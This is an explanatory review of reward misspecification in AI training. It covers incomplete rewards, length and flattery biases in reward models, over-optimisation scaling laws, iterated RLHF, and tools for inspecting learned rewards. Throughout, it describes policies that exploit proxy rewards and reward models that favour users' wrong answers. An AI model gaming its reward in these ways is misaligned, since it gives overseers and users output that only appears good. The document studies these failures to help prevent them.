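Their example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The system then raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, which reduces utility to 14.1. The others don't fall below zero because the squares of negative values would also count toward the limit of 100.

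In other cases the loss has no limit. Suppose x + y can't exceed 0, utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and the robot's reward is x. Utility is −2 when both attributes are 0, drops to −148 when the robot reaches x = 5 and y = −5, and keeps falling as the robot increases x further. If utility were simply x + y, the same move would leave it unchanged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved which conditions make every incomplete reward eventually cause unlimited loss. For each level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The omitted attributes must also be able to fall far enough. How much harm an omission does therefore depends on how the parts of value combine, as in the debate about the fragility of value.

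One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that its reward omits. Any increase in reward is then a real improvement, but the designer has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to update the reward as the world changes. At each update, the person rewards the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates, this guarantees improvement until the top sensitivities become equal. If the robot might waste resources, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case.

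Combining the two remedies produces the best possible outcome. Suppose the recommender has reached 7 for revenue, 5 for engagement quality, 5 for diversity and 1 for well-being, a total of 18. The person now rewards only revenue and well-being, the least and most sensitive attributes, and the system must leave engagement quality and diversity unchanged. It moves revenue and well-being to 5 each, which raises the total to 20.

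So a feature-sparse reward can be enough at each step if someone keeps choosing the right features. But that requires knowing the sensitivity of every attribute, including those the designers left out because they couldn't measure them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit how hard an AI system can optimise.

A reward can also include something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can have severe effects. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100, but the agent must then wait 99 steps before trying again, so it averages 1 per step. If the learned reward also gives 5 for each step spent in a useful state along the way, the agent earns five times as much by staying there forever. Human comparisons could easily produce this mistake, since people who judge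 by regret give credit for progress as well as results.

### Easy cues

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that the responses annotators prefer tend to be longer. Length is easy to compute, so training that favours simple functions may produce a reward model that rewards length even when the extra words add nothing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other such cues, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

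RM-Bench, a test of reward models, measures the effect by varying the style of good and bad answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) explains that style conflicts with quality in the hard pairs. The table shows the accuracy that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports for three reward models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Style favours the better answer | Similar styles | Style favours the worse answer |
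|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| With a correction for several biases | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
| With a correction for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

Style changed the ordinary model's accuracy by 46 percentage points and made it worse than guessing on the hard pairs. The length correction, which came from a single run, reversed the bias and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, the more general test, from 74.0% to 64.6%. The broader correction reduced that accuracy by only 1.5 points.

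People sometimes choose substance over style. *BiasReducer* collects 1,000 pairs in which someone rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting. Because *BiasReducer* selected the pairs on this basis, they show that people make such choices, but not how often.

To tell whether a reward model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue and keep the rest of the response the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and comparing the effect on the reward with people's judgements. A correlation between jargon and reward wouldn't be enough, because longer answers may also contain more jargon, and the reward model could be responding to length.

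*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests on five reward models, most of them near the top of the rankings. In one test, a language model padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model didn't reliably score the original correct answers above incorrect ones, but usually did once the correct answers were padded. Several newer models often scored a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

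When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The order of the answers had effects of between 2% and 28%.

The most worrying result was that reward models preferred a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues tested this only on questions that the model had answered correctly before they added the user's wrong suggestion.

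Fein and colleagues could correct some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged the network's activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and used the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h − (p·h)p,

which removes everything in h that lies along p. The method reduced the biases for length and hedging, and often the one for order. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

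Correcting for agreement didn't work, because a correction that made the models agree less with mistaken users also made them agree less with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. So even a misleading cue that is easy to name can be hard to separate from a useful one.

Correcting for one cue can also strengthen the influence of others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a penalty on length is likely to push policies towards flattery and confident language. It also cites a 2025 study in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted a longer answer.

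### When a good reward model stops being accurate

A reward model can include every important feature and still fail when a policy starts producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this failure as *over-optimisation*, which means training against a learned reward until its score rises while true quality falls.

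The researchers needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

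d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets how fast quality first rises, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n does best at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 responses and a gain of 1. Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a higher proxy score but a gain of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

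Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance from the starting policy as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing this distance was no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

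Random errors in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. Suppose true quality and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, but higher scores still mean higher quality. Gao and colleagues think quality falls because the policy moves outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, so the two kinds of failure can overlap.

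Their experiments leave out errors in human judgement, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. People can prefer a response that only appears to do what they want.

### How far the problem persists

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain of roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log M)),

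where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average.

Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling √(log M) from its value at M = 600 would take 600^4 comparisons, or about 130 billion. The formula also suggests that engineers should let K grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

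The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A simple reward should be easier to learn than the theory implies, because comparisons that show which features matter make the estimated scores of every response more accurate.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They chose the best of up to 8,192 responses on new prompts, or gave higher-scoring responses more weight. The square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak gain, though log M itself fitted nearly as well. These results suggest that real reward models generalise more slowly than one might hope for a simple reward, but they are weak evidence about people's rewards because the labels came from a very large network.

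Over-optimisation also occurs when policies are trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits policies trained with DPO and similar methods, when GPT-4 judges their quality. Correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models that stayed closer to the reference policy relied more on simple features such as length.

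### Should "first" mean "finished"?

Standard RLHF fits the reward model only once. This takes the fewest resources, but the comparisons cover only responses like those of the starting model. The alternative is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process. Each round had four steps:

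1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, using the new comparisons alone or together with earlier ones.
4. They trained a policy on it with PPO.

After one round, the policy's true score fell sharply to below zero once the policy had moved far from the starting model. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive at that distance. Keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy from the original model each round worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

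Keeping all the comparisons gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which would help even if the new responses were no more informative. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one. This is good evidence that the choice of responses people judge matters, as well as the number.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. If their formula holds in every round and the distances add up, dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two then adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

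Refreshing the reward model requires more labels and computation. If each round adds the same number of comparisons and trains on all those collected so far, four rounds take ten units of reward-model training instead of four. Wolf and colleagues tried to save computation by averaging the predictions or weights of earlier reward models, but with small models this was no better than using the latest one. Their policy had only 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current systems.

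New comparisons can also help methods without a separate reward model, as they do in the cases where online DPO wins. The benefit of refreshing is therefore not by itself an argument for two-stage training.

### Learning from behaviour that hasn't happened

A refreshed reward model still learns about a mistake only after some policy has made it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed finding mistakes earlier. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

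1. An agent explores at random, and the program learns to predict what each action will do.
2. The program invents sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program fits a group of reward models to the labels and repeats the process until they stop changing.
3. An agent plans its actions using the learned reward and the learned predictions.

The second stage searches separately for sequences that have the highest predicted reward, have the lowest, make predictions vary most across the reward models, or differ most from anything already labelled. The highest-reward sequences expose bad behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly. A further term, with an adjustable weight, favours realistic sequences.

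In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. A competing method asked for labels on the current policy's behaviour in the training environment, much as one would to refresh a reward model. The policy rarely went near the trap, so the reward model didn't learn about it, and the agent failed 75% of the time.

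The researchers designed this test so that the agent would need to know about places it wouldn't normally visit, so the result shows what ReQueST can do under favourable conditions. ReQueST also did better on a car-racing game, where the training and test conditions were the same. Realism mattered more there, and the best results came from showing only sequences that were possible according to the learned predictions.

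The method's first stage explores randomly, which can itself be dangerous, although engineers can reuse the predictions for many tasks or learn them from safe demonstrations instead. The person has to label individual steps, and may find strange sequences hard to judge. All the labels in these experiments came from simulated users who knew the true reward.

For a chatbot, the first stage is almost unnecessary, because an action only adds a token to the text. Engineers could search for responses with suspiciously high scores and show them to people before releasing anything, which is close to refreshing the reward model during training. The two approaches differ more for an agent that can delete files or send money, because people would much rather judge an imagined mistake than a real one.

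### Can people inspect a learned reward?

A separate reward model may be worth having even if it saves no comparisons, because people can examine it before training a policy on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. In an example they borrow from Yudkowsky, a passenger can't predict the driver's turns but knows the car will end up at the airport. They expect this difference to grow as agents become more capable, because people's objectives will stay about as complicated as they are now.

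Their experiments show that a learned reward can be simple and wrong. In one, an agent on a small grid received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal disappeared when the agent covered it. They trained a network to predict this reward from images taken before and after each move, then measured which pixels affected its output.

The network had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 when one was. In a test of this, removing the goal from the picture raised the output to nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. In another test, with a second goal added and the agent placed on one of the two, the output was close to 0.

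The learned rule matched the true reward in the original environment, where the goal vanished only when the agent reached it. Policies trained on it also performed well in an environment with two goals, even though the reward values it gave were wrong. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail if the agent could destroy the goals, because the agent would be rewarded for destroying them.

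In the video game Seaquest, a learned reward relied mainly on the score display. This did not happen in Breakout, apparently because that game updates the display one step too late. Policies trained on the learned Seaquest reward scored 712, compared with 1,746 for policies trained on the true reward. With the display removed, the scores were 540 and 934 respectively, so the learned reward still contained some useful information. The reward networks learned from exact rewards, and human comparisons would have given them less information.

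Inspection revealed these faults, but not which of them would change a policy's behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't affect the policy's decisions, but swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes can change which one it pursues.

Jenner and Gleave's tool for finding simpler equivalent rewards addresses part of this problem by removing some differences that don't affect the best policy. They tried two measures of simplicity, one based on the size of the rewards and the other on how much the reward changes from one step to the next. Besides the grid, they tested the tool on a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They generated comparisons from a reward that gave credit for progress, as people tend to do, and fitted a reward model to the comparisons.

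The tool made this learned reward much easier to read, but a lot of noise remained. When given the true reward with shaping added, the tool usually recovered a simple reward without noise. So, as on the grid, the noise left in the learned reward was probably real error, which is useful to know before training a policy.

Both sets of experiments used small grids or simple games, where a person can see the reward in a picture. For language models, engineers can make the reward readable from the start. The rubric-based reward in *From Constitutions to Control* has a visible weight for each criterion. One model's preferences produced a positive weight for sycophancy, even though the written principles guiding them discouraged it. The researchers then capped the weights of undesirable behaviours at zero, which made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

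### Correcting and reusing a reward model

Engineers can also correct a reward model they cannot read. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a program that examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and found six cues that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language. GPT-4o then added such cues to rejected responses without improving their content. Further training on these examples made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues, and their general accuracy stayed about the same.

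Besides training one policy with a reward model, engineers can use it to choose the best of several responses, filter training data or search for bad behaviour. Correcting the reward model can improve all of these uses.

Reusing a reward model for another policy has limits, however. Fein and colleagues found that rewards depend slightly on whether a response resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward model might therefore score one policy higher than another of the same quality. A reward model refreshed on one policy's responses may also be less accurate for a policy that makes different mistakes.

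Correcting the reward model doesn't undo what a policy has already learned from it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training an over-optimised policy on newer reward models, it didn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies restarted from the original one improved in every round. Engineers who expect to correct a reward model should therefore keep the original policy and budget for training it again.
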